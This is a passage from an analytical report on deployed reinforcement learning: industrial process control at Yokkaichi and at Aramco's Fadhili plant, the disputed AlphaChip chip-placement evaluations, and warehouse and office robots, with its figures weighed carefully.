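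The policy took direct control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days. It caused no off-specification product, and nobody took over manually. But a member of the production team told Yokogawa that several operators had phoned him to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The uninterrupted run therefore depended on the managers' confidence as well as on the policy.

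The managers were confident in the policy partly because of the safeguards around it. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rules limited what the policy could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks still worked, and separate safety instrumentation backed them up. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to conventional operation.

After a maintenance shutdown, the policy resumed control and ran for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the policy in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems caused by the model.

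Badgwell's offset objection seemed strongest for direct control of valves. It matters less on this column because the owner does not need the level to be exactly on target. The production team accepts a range of plus or minus 5% and hopes a new version will narrow it to about 2%. If the new version fails, the team plans to go back to the present one.

Yokogawa's accounts differ on how much maintenance the policy has needed. In its announcement of the adoption, Yokogawa (2023) says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. In its later account, Yokogawa says a new, more stable version began operation in April 2022. Both may be true if the old model still worked and engineers improved it anyway. The difference matters to other owners because a policy that still works after changes to the plant is much cheaper to maintain than one that needs retraining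 after every shutdown.

### What the 40% steam saving measures

According to Yokogawa, the policy cut steam use by 40% compared with operators working by hand. That figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's total steam use (a hypothetical share), the total would fall by 10%.

The baseline also limits what the result can show about RL. Few control engineers would consider it impossible for MPC to manage two valves and one level with a preference for cheap heat. ENEOS Materials had tried advanced control and given up, which is some evidence that the problem was hard, but neither it nor Yokogawa has described how good that attempt was. A new attempt at MPC with the same simulator, Yokogawa specialists and 18 months might have achieved much of the saving.

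This hardly matters to the owner, because the real alternative was manual control, and the learned controller used less steam and relieved the operators of a tedious job. The 40% figure is almost irrelevant to someone deciding whether to replace a well-tuned MPC controller. Sakura would probably agree, because his team looked for a task where conventional control was not working well.

### Several controllers in one gas plant

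In October 2025 Yokogawa and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, announced a larger installation of FKDPP at the Fadhili gas plant. It controls the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. In such a unit, the gas rises through a column while an amine solution runs down and absorbs the acid gases. Steam then drives the acid gases out of the solution in a second column, and pumps return the solution to the first. Circulating less amine saves steam and pumping power, but circulating too little leaves acid gas in the product.

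Yokogawa coordinated several learned controllers for different sections. It calls them AI agents, but they are RL policies for particular pieces of equipment, not chatbots that use tools. The sections affect one another, since a change in the amine leaving one column soon reaches the other. A policy trained for one section can therefore face new conditions when another policy starts controlling a neighboring section.

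According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, the companies introduced the controllers in three phases, adding sections until they reached the core of the process. This makes faults easier to trace because engineers can see how the plant behaves with one group of controllers before they add another. As in Yokkaichi, the controllers learned in a simulator, engineers evaluated their reliability, and the plant's existing safety functions stayed in use.

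In the first results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. The steam saving probably follows from the amine saving, since a unit that circulates less amine needs less steam to clean it. The companies did not say what they were comparing with, how long they had measured or whether the gas and the weather were similar in both periods. They said a detailed evaluation was still under way, but they do not appear to have published it. Fadhili is therefore good evidence that a large energy company was willing to give RL direct control of an important unit, but the size of the savings is only weakly supported.

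### What the three deployments have in common

ENEOS Materials used its policy for a task that conventional control had failed to automate. Google's cooling plants already ran on automatic rules, and Gamble and Gao considered its data centres highly optimised even before the first trial. A learned controller therefore doesn't need an unsolved control problem to stay in service. Such a problem does make the decision to use one easier, because the new controller has to beat only manual operation, and the owner frees up operators' time even if the energy saving is small.

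The number of actions varies even more. The policy in Yokkaichi moves two valves. Google's software considered billions of possible actions. IBTimes UK's *Google uses DeepMind technology to cut down power consumption in data centres* reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis put the number of variables the software controlled at about 120. Google restricted the range of the software's actions. Having few valves simplifies training and review, but Google's system shows that an owner can accept many more variables if the limits are clear.

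Slow processes helped at Google and in Yokkaichi. A decision every five or 15 minutes leaves time for a second check, and people can carry out a policy's advice themselves before the policy gets direct control. Nobody could carry out the commands that a walking robot sends to its motors many times a second. Fadhili fits the pattern less well. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* calls acid gas removal one of the most dynamic parts of a gas plant. Aramco and Yokogawa do not mention an advisory stage there, but they increased the policies' authority section by section.

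All three owners handed over control in stages, which suggests they used the extra time mainly for validation. In Yokkaichi, the lack of proof delayed direct control by at least six months but did not stop the project, because each stage produced the evidence the owner wanted before starting the next. A staged handover only works where an early mistake does little damage or a person can catch it.

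Google could fall back on automatic rules, which do not degrade with disuse. At Yokkaichi, the fallback was for operators to set the two valves manually. Operators who seldom adjust those valves may gradually lose the skill, and new staff may never learn it, so this fallback could become less reliable the longer the policy runs well. ENEOS Materials has not reported this problem, but occasional periods of manual operation would be a sensible precaution.

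Independent safety equipment mattered most at the two process plants, where a failure could release flammable or toxic material. Google's safeguards were mostly extra checks inside the control system, which is reasonable when the likely harm is overheated servers.

Personal trust is harder to copy. Before the Yokkaichi project, the Yokogawa manager who proposed it and the plant's head of production engineering had served together on a committee that wrote a guideline for judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. In the guideline, published by Japan's fire and disaster agency (FDMA), an AI vendor complains that plant owners are hard to convince. Yokogawa approached an owner who was already familiar with the issue, and a government subsidy supported the trial. Another supplier with an equally good policy might not have been given a trial.

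### How far the figures can be trusted

All the reported savings figures for these plants come from the owner, the supplier or both. Gamble and Gao helped build the system they describe, Yokogawa sells FKDPP, and no outside engineer has published measurements from Yokkaichi or Fadhili. The claim of long service at Yokkaichi is still fairly reliable, and more so than the percentages, because a named manager at the owner confirmed it publicly and the company would gain little by running a controller that spoiled its product. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings in data centres are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would achieve. It also notes that the industry's best-known benchmark is still Google's 2016 result, which came from a trial in which people entered the settings by hand.

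The three cases cannot provide a success rate either, because companies seldom announce that they have switched a controller off. Google's current page might look the same if the company had gone back to ordinary rules in 2020 or moved to a much better learned controller.

It is also unclear whether JSR extended AI control beyond the original column in Yokkaichi. In 2022 its head of production technology said the company would expand the operations under AI control, and the production team later hoped to use FKDPP in polymerisation, a harder process. Sakura's talk, four years after the 2022 statement, was still about the same column and its two valves.

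## Independent tests of reinforcement learning for chip placement

Unlike the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, Google's RL method for laying out computer chips has been tested repeatedly by outsiders. Google reports that the method has produced layouts for several generations of its chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) found that the method mostly did worse than simulated annealing, an algorithm from the 1980s. Physical safety cannot explain why the method's adoption is in dispute, because engineers examine each layout in software and can discard a bad one before anyone manufactures the chip.

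### How the method places the large components

A modern chip contains millions of logic gates, called standard cells, and some much larger components, called macros, many of which are memories. The netlist records which components need wires between them. In macro placement, engineers choose positions for the macros, and software then fits the standard cells around them and routes the wires. Long wires delay signals and use power, and too many wires in one area may not all fit. Engineers revise such layouts for months and wait up to 72 hours for the design software to evaluate each one, according to *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), the *Nature* paper that introduced Google's method.

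Mirhoseini and colleagues treated placement as a game. They divided the chip surface into a grid, and the policy places one macro at a time in a grid cell. The software rules out cells where the macro would break a limit. After the last macro, a simple program positions clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs. Only then does the policy receive a reward:

$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

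*W* is the estimated wirelength, *C* the congestion and *D* the density, and λ and γ are weights. The reward at every earlier step is zero. Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying problem is a contextual bandit, the simpler kind of problem that chiller control came close to being. They split it into steps because this made the limits easier to meet.

The policy processes the netlist with a graph neural network. For each connection, the network computes a summary of the two components that the connection joins. It then describes each component by averaging the summaries of its connections. The network repeats both steps, so the description of a macro reflects its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. The researchers first trained this network to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished layouts.

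They then pre-trained the policy, meaning they trained it on earlier designs before using it on the new one. Pre-training on 20 blocks (modules of a chip) took 48 hours. Fine-tuning on a new block took up to six hours on 16 graphics processors (GPUs).

The paper compares the method with human engineers on five blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for running AI. On all five, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in the RL layout than in the engineers' layout. The RL layout also used less power on three blocks. But the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was larger in the RL layout on three blocks. The results were therefore good, but less uniform than the paper's claim of "superior or comparable" layouts "in all key metrics" suggests.

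### How a layout can win on the reward and lose on the chip

The reward is a proxy for the speed and power of the finished chip. Training needs many thousands of scores, and a full evaluation is far too slow to supply them, so the reward is a quick estimate that does not include timing or power.

In an example with invented numbers, a block has three wires, and every signal must arrive within 1,000 picoseconds (ps). Wire 1 follows logic that takes 900 ps, and its signal changes every clock cycle. Wires 2 and 3 follow logic that takes 500 ps, and their signals change once every ten cycles. Each millimetre of wire adds 100 ps. The two layouts below are equally dense and congested.

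| Invented block | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of wires 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 1 and 1 mm | 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 mm |
| Total wirelength | 4 mm | 5.5 mm |
| Slowest signal | 1,100 ps | 950 ps |
| Average length of wire that switches per cycle | 2.2 mm | 1.0 mm |

Layout A scores better on the proxy because it has less wire. But A misses the deadline by 100 ps, while B meets it. A's wires also use more than twice as much power as B's, since a wire uses power mainly when its signal changes.

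A designer who knew that wire 1 was critical could give it more weight in the wirelength term. But which signal is slowest often depends on decisions the software makes later, such as which wires take a detour.

### The first UCSD tests

Google released code for the method, called Circuit Training, in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested it on three open processor designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. They laid out each design in an older 45-nanometre technology and a newer 12-nanometre one, giving six test cases. They then completed every layout with a commercial tool from Cadence, a chip-design software company, to compare the final wirelength, power and timing.

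Their main baseline was simulated annealing. It starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with probability

$$p = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where Δ is the increase in cost and *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the run. With *T* at 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 has a 37% chance of staying. Near the end the chance is practically zero. Early on, the algorithm can therefore escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve.

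Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than RL in four of the six cases and used less wire in five. RL had the smaller total of missed deadlines in four. Human experts beat RL on the final measures for BlackParrot and MemPool, the two larger designs. Annealing also had a lower proxy cost than RL on each of 17 older academic designs.

### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) argue in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the UCSD group did not test their method at all. Their main objection is that the group did not pre-train the policy, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. On Ariane, a policy without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six.

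They also object that UCSD used 26 programs to collect experience, about 20 times fewer than the 512 in the *Nature* work, and eight GPUs instead of 16. They say that training stopped too early on all four test cases for which UCSD had published full training curves, and that the chips were unrepresentative. Below 10 nm, manufacturers often print one layer in several passes, which causes routing problems at lower densities, so the proxy's weights might need adjusting for older technologies.

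Their strongest evidence is that Google used the layouts in its chips. They count 10 RL layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, plus seven in Google's Axion processor. In a blind test in May 2020, the engineer responsible for each of 20 TPU blocks ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. RL beat one leading commercial placer by 13 blocks to 4, with three ties, and another by 15 to 1, with four ties. The vendors' licences forbid Google from naming the products or publishing the detailed comparison.

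### The updated tests

The UCSD group answered most of these objections in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. By then Google had named the method AlphaChip and released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks.

| Google's objection | What the updated study did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Fine-tuned Google's released model and also pre-trained models of its own | Google's 20 training blocks are private |
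| Too little computing power | Used 256 collectors and eight GPUs | Half of each *Nature* figure |
| Training stopped too early | Ran up to 400 iterations, twice the suggested number, and retried failed runs | Some runs never converged |
| Unrepresentative chips | Added 7 nm versions of all three designs and Google's own public 7 nm test case | No TPU block |
| Errors in rewritten code | Scored every final layout with Google's own program | Little of importance |

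The computing shortfall is less serious than it looks. In an earlier paper, Google researchers recommended the eight-GPU setup and indicated that extra collectors speed up training without improving the result. On Google's public test case, the UCSD runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's repository, which suggests that the UCSD team ran the method properly. The lack of a TPU block is more important, and only Google can supply one.

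The researchers also strengthened the annealing. It now runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses them nine times, each time replacing all the layouts with copies of the best eight. It needs a quarter as many processors as their earlier version.

The results for BlackParrot at 45 nm show how badly the proxy can mislead. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst missed deadline (ps) | Sum of missed deadlines (ns) | Hours |
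|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 1,203 | 56.8 |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 1,487 | 64.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 3,013 | 11.2 |
| RePlAce (academic placer) | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 356 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | 322 | Under 12 |

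The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Annealing has the best proxy cost but by far the largest total timing violation. Annealing is therefore better than AlphaChip at minimizing proxy cost, the task Google set, but that doesn't make it the better way to design this chip.

The weights explain part of this. UCSD followed advice from Google engineers and set both to 0.5, so wirelength contributes only 7% of AlphaChip's cost here. The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01. With those weights, the human's layout would have the lower cost, at about 0.078 against 0.084 for AlphaChip's. This recalculation does not predict AlphaChip's result if trained with those weights, because it would have trained towards a different layout. But it shows that the proxy's ranking of the same two layouts depends on the choice of weights, as in the Darmstadt heating network.

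AlphaChip still did worse than the human expert on the 7 nm BlackParrot, where it used 36% more wire and its sum of missed deadlines was four times as large. Across all nine combinations of design and technology, Cheng and colleagues found that annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and used less wire in seven, while AlphaChip had the smaller sum of missed deadlines in six.

AlphaChip's lead on timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because timing varies a lot from run to run. The researchers trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane, and the sum of missed deadlines ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, with a mean of 160. Across ten annealing runs, the sum ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds, with a mean of 94. A single run of each method could easily have put either one ahead. Wirelength was much more stable, and AlphaChip's was 12% longer than annealing's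 on average.

They also took 30 AlphaChip layouts of this chip and measured how well the proxy ranked them, using Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The rank correlation (τ) between proxy cost and the total time by which signals missed their deadlines was 0.09. The layout with the lower proxy cost therefore had better timing in about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. It had lower power in about 66% of pairs and shorter wirelength in about 70%.

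Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar test in the 2023 study. They pointed out that machine learning often uses weakly correlated proxies, and that UCSD had included only layouts with a low proxy cost. Leaving out poor layouts does tend to lower the correlation, and the proxy may still be useful for rejecting them. But a designer usually has to choose among good layouts, and the proxy is little help with that.

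### What pre-training changed

Google was right that pre-training matters. On the 45 nm BlackParrot, fine-tuning the released model gave 31% less wire than training from scratch. The researchers also joined four copies of Google's 7 nm Ariane into a design with 532 macros, because Google had mentioned production blocks with more than 500 macros. Training from scratch failed completely on this design, but the pre-trained model produced a usable layout.

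Even so, that layout needed 14% more wire than annealing's and took 189 hours to produce instead of 10. AlphaChip did scale slightly better. Its wirelength was 3.7% more than four times its result for the single Ariane, while annealing's was 6.4% more.

Pre-training did not deliver the promised gain in speed on the ordinary Ariane designs, where fine-tuning took about as long as training from scratch. UCSD's own pre-trained models also did worse than Google's. When the researchers pre-trained on more varied versions of MemPool, training stopped converging. A company without Google's stock of designs might have trouble producing an equally good model.

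### The editorial and legal disputes

The dispute also concerns research conduct. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) reviews the 2023 UCSD study and an unpublished study from inside Google. He concludes that the *Nature* paper used weak baselines, left out important steps and did not improve on existing methods. One omitted step used component positions from a commercial tool to group the standard cells. The 2023 study found that using these positions shortened the wires by 7% to 10%. Google had maintained that there was no such benefit, and the updated study found none on the 7 nm Ariane.

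Several of the critics have connections to the dispute. In an earlier version of his critique, *The False Dawn* (2023), Markov states that he works at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. He adds that Kahng, a senior member of the UCSD group, supervised his doctorate and has identified himself as a reviewer of the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov also helped write the unpublished Google study without disclosing it in his review. Goldie and colleagues have an interest too, since they developed the method.

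*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while its editors investigated. In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the original researchers. Goldie and colleagues regard this as vindication, while Markov says the addendum leaves the main concerns unanswered.

Google dismissed a researcher who had challenged the work internally, and he sued for wrongful termination in 2022. His court filings allege fraud, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher had said he lacked evidence for his suspicion. According to Markov, the case moved ahead in August 2023.

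### Why Google's use of the method did not settle the question

Google's use of AlphaChip is compatible with UCSD's results. A chip company can generate several layouts of a block, evaluate them and keep the best, so RL can be useful even if it isn't the best method on average. In the repeated tests on the 7 nm Ariane, choosing the best of nine AlphaChip runs would have cut the total time by which signals missed their deadlines from an average of 160 nanoseconds to 60. Choosing the best of ten annealing runs would have cut it from 94 to 37, so being able to choose among runs is not by itself a reason to prefer RL.

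The TPU team was slow to trust the method, even though it posed no safety risk. Goldie and colleagues recall working for a long time to persuade the team to use their layouts after the method was already beating human experts on the team's measures. They consider this caution reasonable because the team had to deliver efficient and reliable chips. Validation slowed adoption inside Google but did not prevent it.

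For other companies, the most important obstacle is probably the quality of existing commercial placers. A company that already licenses a good one has little reason to add AlphaChip unless AlphaChip does better. In UCSD's tests, the Cadence placer's layouts used less wire than AlphaChip's in all nine cases, and it finished BlackParrot in 20 minutes. Google's blind test favored AlphaChip, and Goldie and colleagues object that UCSD compared their method with software released years later. UCSD responded by running the 2019 and 2020 versions of the Cadence placer on the 7 nm Ariane, and both still produced layouts with less wire than AlphaChip's.

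Google's blind test also used different blocks, and its own staff ran it. The disagreement is hard to resolve because outsiders cannot repeat the test unless Google releases its TPU blocks, or at least disguised versions of them. For *Updates Spark Uproar* (2024), Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and did not receive any. Chip companies have good commercial reasons to keep their designs secret, and UCSD could not publish its 12 nm designs in full either. But the secrecy means other companies can learn little from Google's success about their own chances of success.

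Poor reproducibility is also a practical problem for design teams, because a team that changes one part of a chip and reruns the placer wants to know that any difference came from its change. In the updated study, when two AlphaChip runs used the same machine, netlist and random seed, sometimes one converged and the other failed. Annealing gave identical results each time.

Computing cost is a weaker explanation. At the cloud prices UCSD quotes, fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot would cost about $2,100, compared with $36 for annealing. The difference matters to a university that wants to repeat hundreds of runs, but it is trivial for a company designing an advanced chip. The 64-hour wait is a bigger burden because engineers revise their designs often.

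Markov mentions evaluations at several chip-design companies but doesn't name them or give their reasons. The case that AlphaChip performs weakly against good baselines therefore comes from published tests, not from a documented decision by a company to reject it after a trial. At least one outside company, Taiwan's MediaTek, adopted the method and extended it for its most advanced chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024).

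Search methods have also kept improving. In a 2026 contest on the 17 older designs, entrants had to minimise the same kind of proxy cost within a time limit. The winning team combined several starting layouts with millions of small trial moves, as Naveen Venkat describes in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. He does not mention RL. The contest did not score timing, so it shows how well search minimises the proxy cost but not whether the chips would be faster.

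### RL inside commercial design software

Chip companies have been more willing to use RL to tune conventional design tools than for placement itself. In Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus, a learning algorithm chooses settings for the vendor's conventional tools, runs them and compares the results. The algorithm can use measurements from the completed layout, which avoids much of the proxy problem, and tools that engineers already trust still produce the layout. This resembles a policy that chooses setpoints for existing control loops. The vendors sell the algorithm together with their conventional tools, so customer numbers are weak evidence of how much RL itself contributes.

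By late 2026 the vendors were promoting AI agents, systems built on general-purpose models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys had announced seven specialised agents and planned general availability by the end of the year. In November, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) that its general-purpose models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip. These systems work on much more of the design process than macro placement, so their success would not show that AlphaChip's approach was right.

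RL is still part of this newer work, because some start-ups turn chip-design tasks into training exercises for general-purpose models. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese market analysis, considers these start-ups and the makers of design agents the best near-term prospects. It identifies data and existing designs as the main barrier, since most real designs stay inside chip companies. Ricursive, founded by members of the AlphaChip team, reached a $4 billion valuation, but Huxiu warns that companies like it may struggle to obtain data because chip companies see them as competitors.

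## Robots in warehouses and other workplaces

When a warehouse robot drops a jar, someone has to clean up before work continues, whereas a chip designer can simply discard a bad layout. RL has a different history in each of three robotics tasks: handling objects, walking, and routing fleets of vehicles. As of 2026, RL policies trained in simulators control the legs of commercial walking robots. Commercial handling robots mostly imitate human demonstrations or combine engineered motions with learned predictions, and RL has only recently begun to improve on these methods. Fleet routing still depends largely on planning algorithms.

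### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Google ran the best-known early study of robotic handling, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), which trained seven robot arms to pick objects out of bins. Each arm had a two-fingered gripper and a camera over its shoulder. At each step the policy chose a small movement of the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop. The reward was 1 if the arm ended the attempt holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each step.

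The policy searched for the action with the highest learned estimate of the return, *Q*(*s*,*a*). A gripper can move in infinitely many ways, so the software could not score every action. It sampled 64 actions, kept the six with the highest estimates, sampled another 64 close to those six, and sent the best one to the arm.

The arms made 580,000 grasps in about 800 robot hours over four months, with very little human help. After each attempt, the arm tried to drop whatever it was holding back into the bin, which also reset the scene. Software compared photographs of the bin from before and after the drop, and a difference meant the arm had been holding something. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms alone at night and on weekends.

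A policy trained only on these records succeeded in 87% of grasps on objects it had never encountered. After another 28,000 grasps under its own control, it reached 96%. An earlier Google method, which optimized only the next grasp, reached 78%. The new policy also learned to separate blocks before grasping one and to follow a ball that rolled away.

Kalashnikov and colleagues, like the cooling-plant researchers, found that they needed varied data. In simulation, they trained one policy on 300,000 steps from a scripted controller and another on 300,000 steps from a mediocre learned policy. The first succeeded in 20% of grasps and the second in 37%. A third policy, trained on 150,000 steps from each source, succeeded in 86%.

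The 96% figure comes from a fairly easy test, because the arm could pick any object and then put it back. In a harder test, one arm had 30 grasp attempts per trial to empty a bin of 28 objects. It succeeded in 76% of attempts and emptied the bin in two of five trials. Small objects often ended up in corners the arm couldn't reach because of limits on its movement. A warehouse would also need the arm to pick a particular item, place it somewhere else and leave it undamaged, all of which are harder to check by comparing two photographs.

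### Sorting waste in three office buildings

*Deep RL at Scale*, by Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), tested RL outside the laboratory. Google and Everyday Robots, a robotics project at Google's parent company Alphabet, sent 23 wheeled robots with arms to 30 waste stations in three office buildings. Office workers often put waste in the wrong bin, and the robots had to move each misplaced item to the right one.

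The robots could not learn to sort from scratch, because a random policy would almost never succeed. They started with policies trained in simulation and a scripted grasp that worked about 20% of the time. The researchers then trained them on 15 tasks of increasing difficulty, from lifting any object to moving a misplaced one to the correct bin. A separate vision model marked each misplaced object with a coloured dot that showed where it belonged.

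Most of the practice took place in "robot classrooms", where 20 robots sorted all day at 20 waste stations. The classrooms produced 540,000 episodes in four months, while the office buildings contributed 32,500. The final training set held 9,527 hours of robot experience.

This project needed much more human work than the grasping study. People rearranged the waste several times a day, because once the robot had sorted it, there was nothing left to practise on. They also looked at images from every episode and marked whether the robot had sorted the object. If we assume a modest five seconds per episode, checking the images would take about 800 hours.

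The final policy sorted 84% of misplaced objects in nine difficult classroom scenes, compared with 67% for a version trained only in simulation. The researchers had to take unusual care when simulating soft objects. When they modelled crisp packets as rigid, the policy could not grasp them in simulation and learned to stop trying immediately, even with packets in the real world.

In the offices, the robots reduced the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two periods when the pandemic kept most people at home. The reduction fell to 39% once workers returned and the robots encountered overflowing bins, spilled liquids and packaging too large to grip. Herzog and colleagues mention 3,803 station visits over the whole project, but the three periods with published results include only 343, of which 277 were in the last period. The 39% figure is therefore the best guide to ordinary use. That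 reduction is useful, but a building manager would still need people to sort the remaining waste.

Two well-known robotics groups closed between 2020 and 2023. OpenAI, which had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research, saying that other approaches allowed faster progress in RL. Alphabet shut Everyday Robots as a separate project in early 2023, during company-wide cost cuts, and moved some of its staff and technology into Google Research. These explanations concern research priorities and budgets, so they are weak evidence about any particular technical barrier.

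### What limited Amazon's stowing robot

Amazon's engineers have described in unusual detail a robot that puts incoming stock into fabric shelves in a working warehouse. People do this job more than 14 billion times a year. Each shelf compartment already holds other items and has elastic bands across the front. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) write in *Stow* that the variety of items and the business's demands for speed and few defects had kept robots out of this job.

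Amazon's robot uses a library of engineered movements rather than an RL policy. For example, it slides a thin metal plank into a compartment and sweeps the contents to one side. Learned vision models estimate the free space, and planning software matches items to compartments. Separate machines turn the item to the right angle and hold the elastic bands open.

Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts:

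| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% | None |
| Item not stored, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot loses a cycle and can try again |
| An item falls to the floor | 3.8% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | May cause trouble when the shelf moves |
| Damage to an item | 0.2% | Amazon loses stock |

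The robot succeeded in 91% of attempts when it could use existing space, but only 67% when it had to make room by sweeping. In March 2025 the robots stored 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stored 243. This was close to fast enough, though below the design target of 300. Hudson and colleagues consider defects a larger obstacle to expansion than speed.

Unfamiliar items caused problems that are hard to anticipate. One soft toy caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and slid to the floor, and the force sensors didn't detect the problem because the toy was so soft. Books were a frequent source of damage because their pages folded back against neighbouring items. The warehouse stocks more than a million products and keeps adding new ones, so engineers cannot write a rule for each.

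Part of the system does learn from its own results, in a way that resembles RL. For each possible move, a model predicts the probability of success *p*, and two others predict how long a success and a failure would take, *t*₁ and *t*₀. If the robot has stored *N* items in *T* seconds, its expected rate after the move is

$$p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Suppose a robot has stored 100 items in 1,500 seconds, a rate of 240 an hour. A direct insertion with a 91% chance of success, taking 11 seconds if it works and 18 if it fails, gives an expected rate of 240.3. A sweep with a 67% chance of success, taking 14 seconds if it works and 20 if it fails, gives 239.1, so the robot chooses the insertion. The same sweep would raise the average of a robot running below about 150 items an hour. The formula therefore makes the robot take more risks when its rate is low.

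In a randomised test on one workcell, this model raised the rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. To collect training data, the software relaxed its margins or chose a movement at random in up to 5% of decisions. It needed this exploration because the old rules always put the largest item into the smallest space that would hold it, so the records contained few examples of other choices. The chiller controllers explored at the same rate and for the same reason. Like them, Amazon's model is closer to a contextual bandit than to RL with long-delayed rewards. Engineers must also collect new data whenever they change the robot's movements.

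Amazon has also used learned predictions to improve its package-handling robots. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) trained a model to adjust where the robot grips a package and which suction cups it uses. Over more than two million picks in test workcells, failures fell by 20% compared with rule-based picking.

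### How many failures a warehouse can absorb

A success rate that looks excellent in a research paper may be too low for a warehouse. If a group of robots makes 1,000 picks an hour, roughly the output of four or five Amazon stowing robots, and a person has to spend two minutes (an invented figure) on each failure, the work adds up as follows.

| Success rate per pick | Interventions an hour | Human work per hour | Such groups one person could cover |
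|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 40 | 80 minutes | Fewer than one |
| 99% | 10 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 minutes | 30 |

Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number of failures people must handle by nine-tenths, but the improvement is hard to verify. At 99.9%, a test of 1,000 picks would produce one failure on average, and more than a third of such tests would produce none. A warehouse therefore needs many thousands of picks to tell an adequate robot from a slightly inadequate one.

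Errors also accumulate over longer jobs. The supermarket robot in *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025) placed more than 98% of objects correctly, but completed only 87% of its 70 tasks of about ten objects each. If every placement had an independent 98% chance of success, a ten-object task would succeed 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). All the picking failures came from misidentifying products that lacked their own recognition model.

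A higher failure rate is acceptable if the robot can detect its failures. If it retried every failed pick and each attempt had a 96% chance of success, only 1.6 picks in 1,000 would fail twice. The real number would be higher, because a gripper that fails to pick an object once will probably fail to pick it again. Amazon can still tolerate far more failed attempts that leave the item in the gripper than attempts that drop it. At the rates Hudson and colleagues report, each robot would produce about 13 defects an hour, including ten dropped items. The number of failures that a person has to fix is more useful to a warehouse manager than the overall success rate.

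### Practice after imitation

Many newer handling robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. People first operate the robot by remote control, and the model learns to imitate them. Imitation avoids most of the early exploration that made the waste-sorting project laborious. But the quality of the demonstrations limits the model, and small errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

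The start-up Physical Intelligence uses RL to improve the model after this stage. The robot attempts a task, sometimes with a person taking over to correct a mistake, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. Each step costs a reward of −1, and a failure at the end costs a large additional penalty. A second network learns to predict the remaining return *V* from the current camera images. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π∗0.6*, the software then calculates the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went than expected:

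$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} r_k + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t)$$

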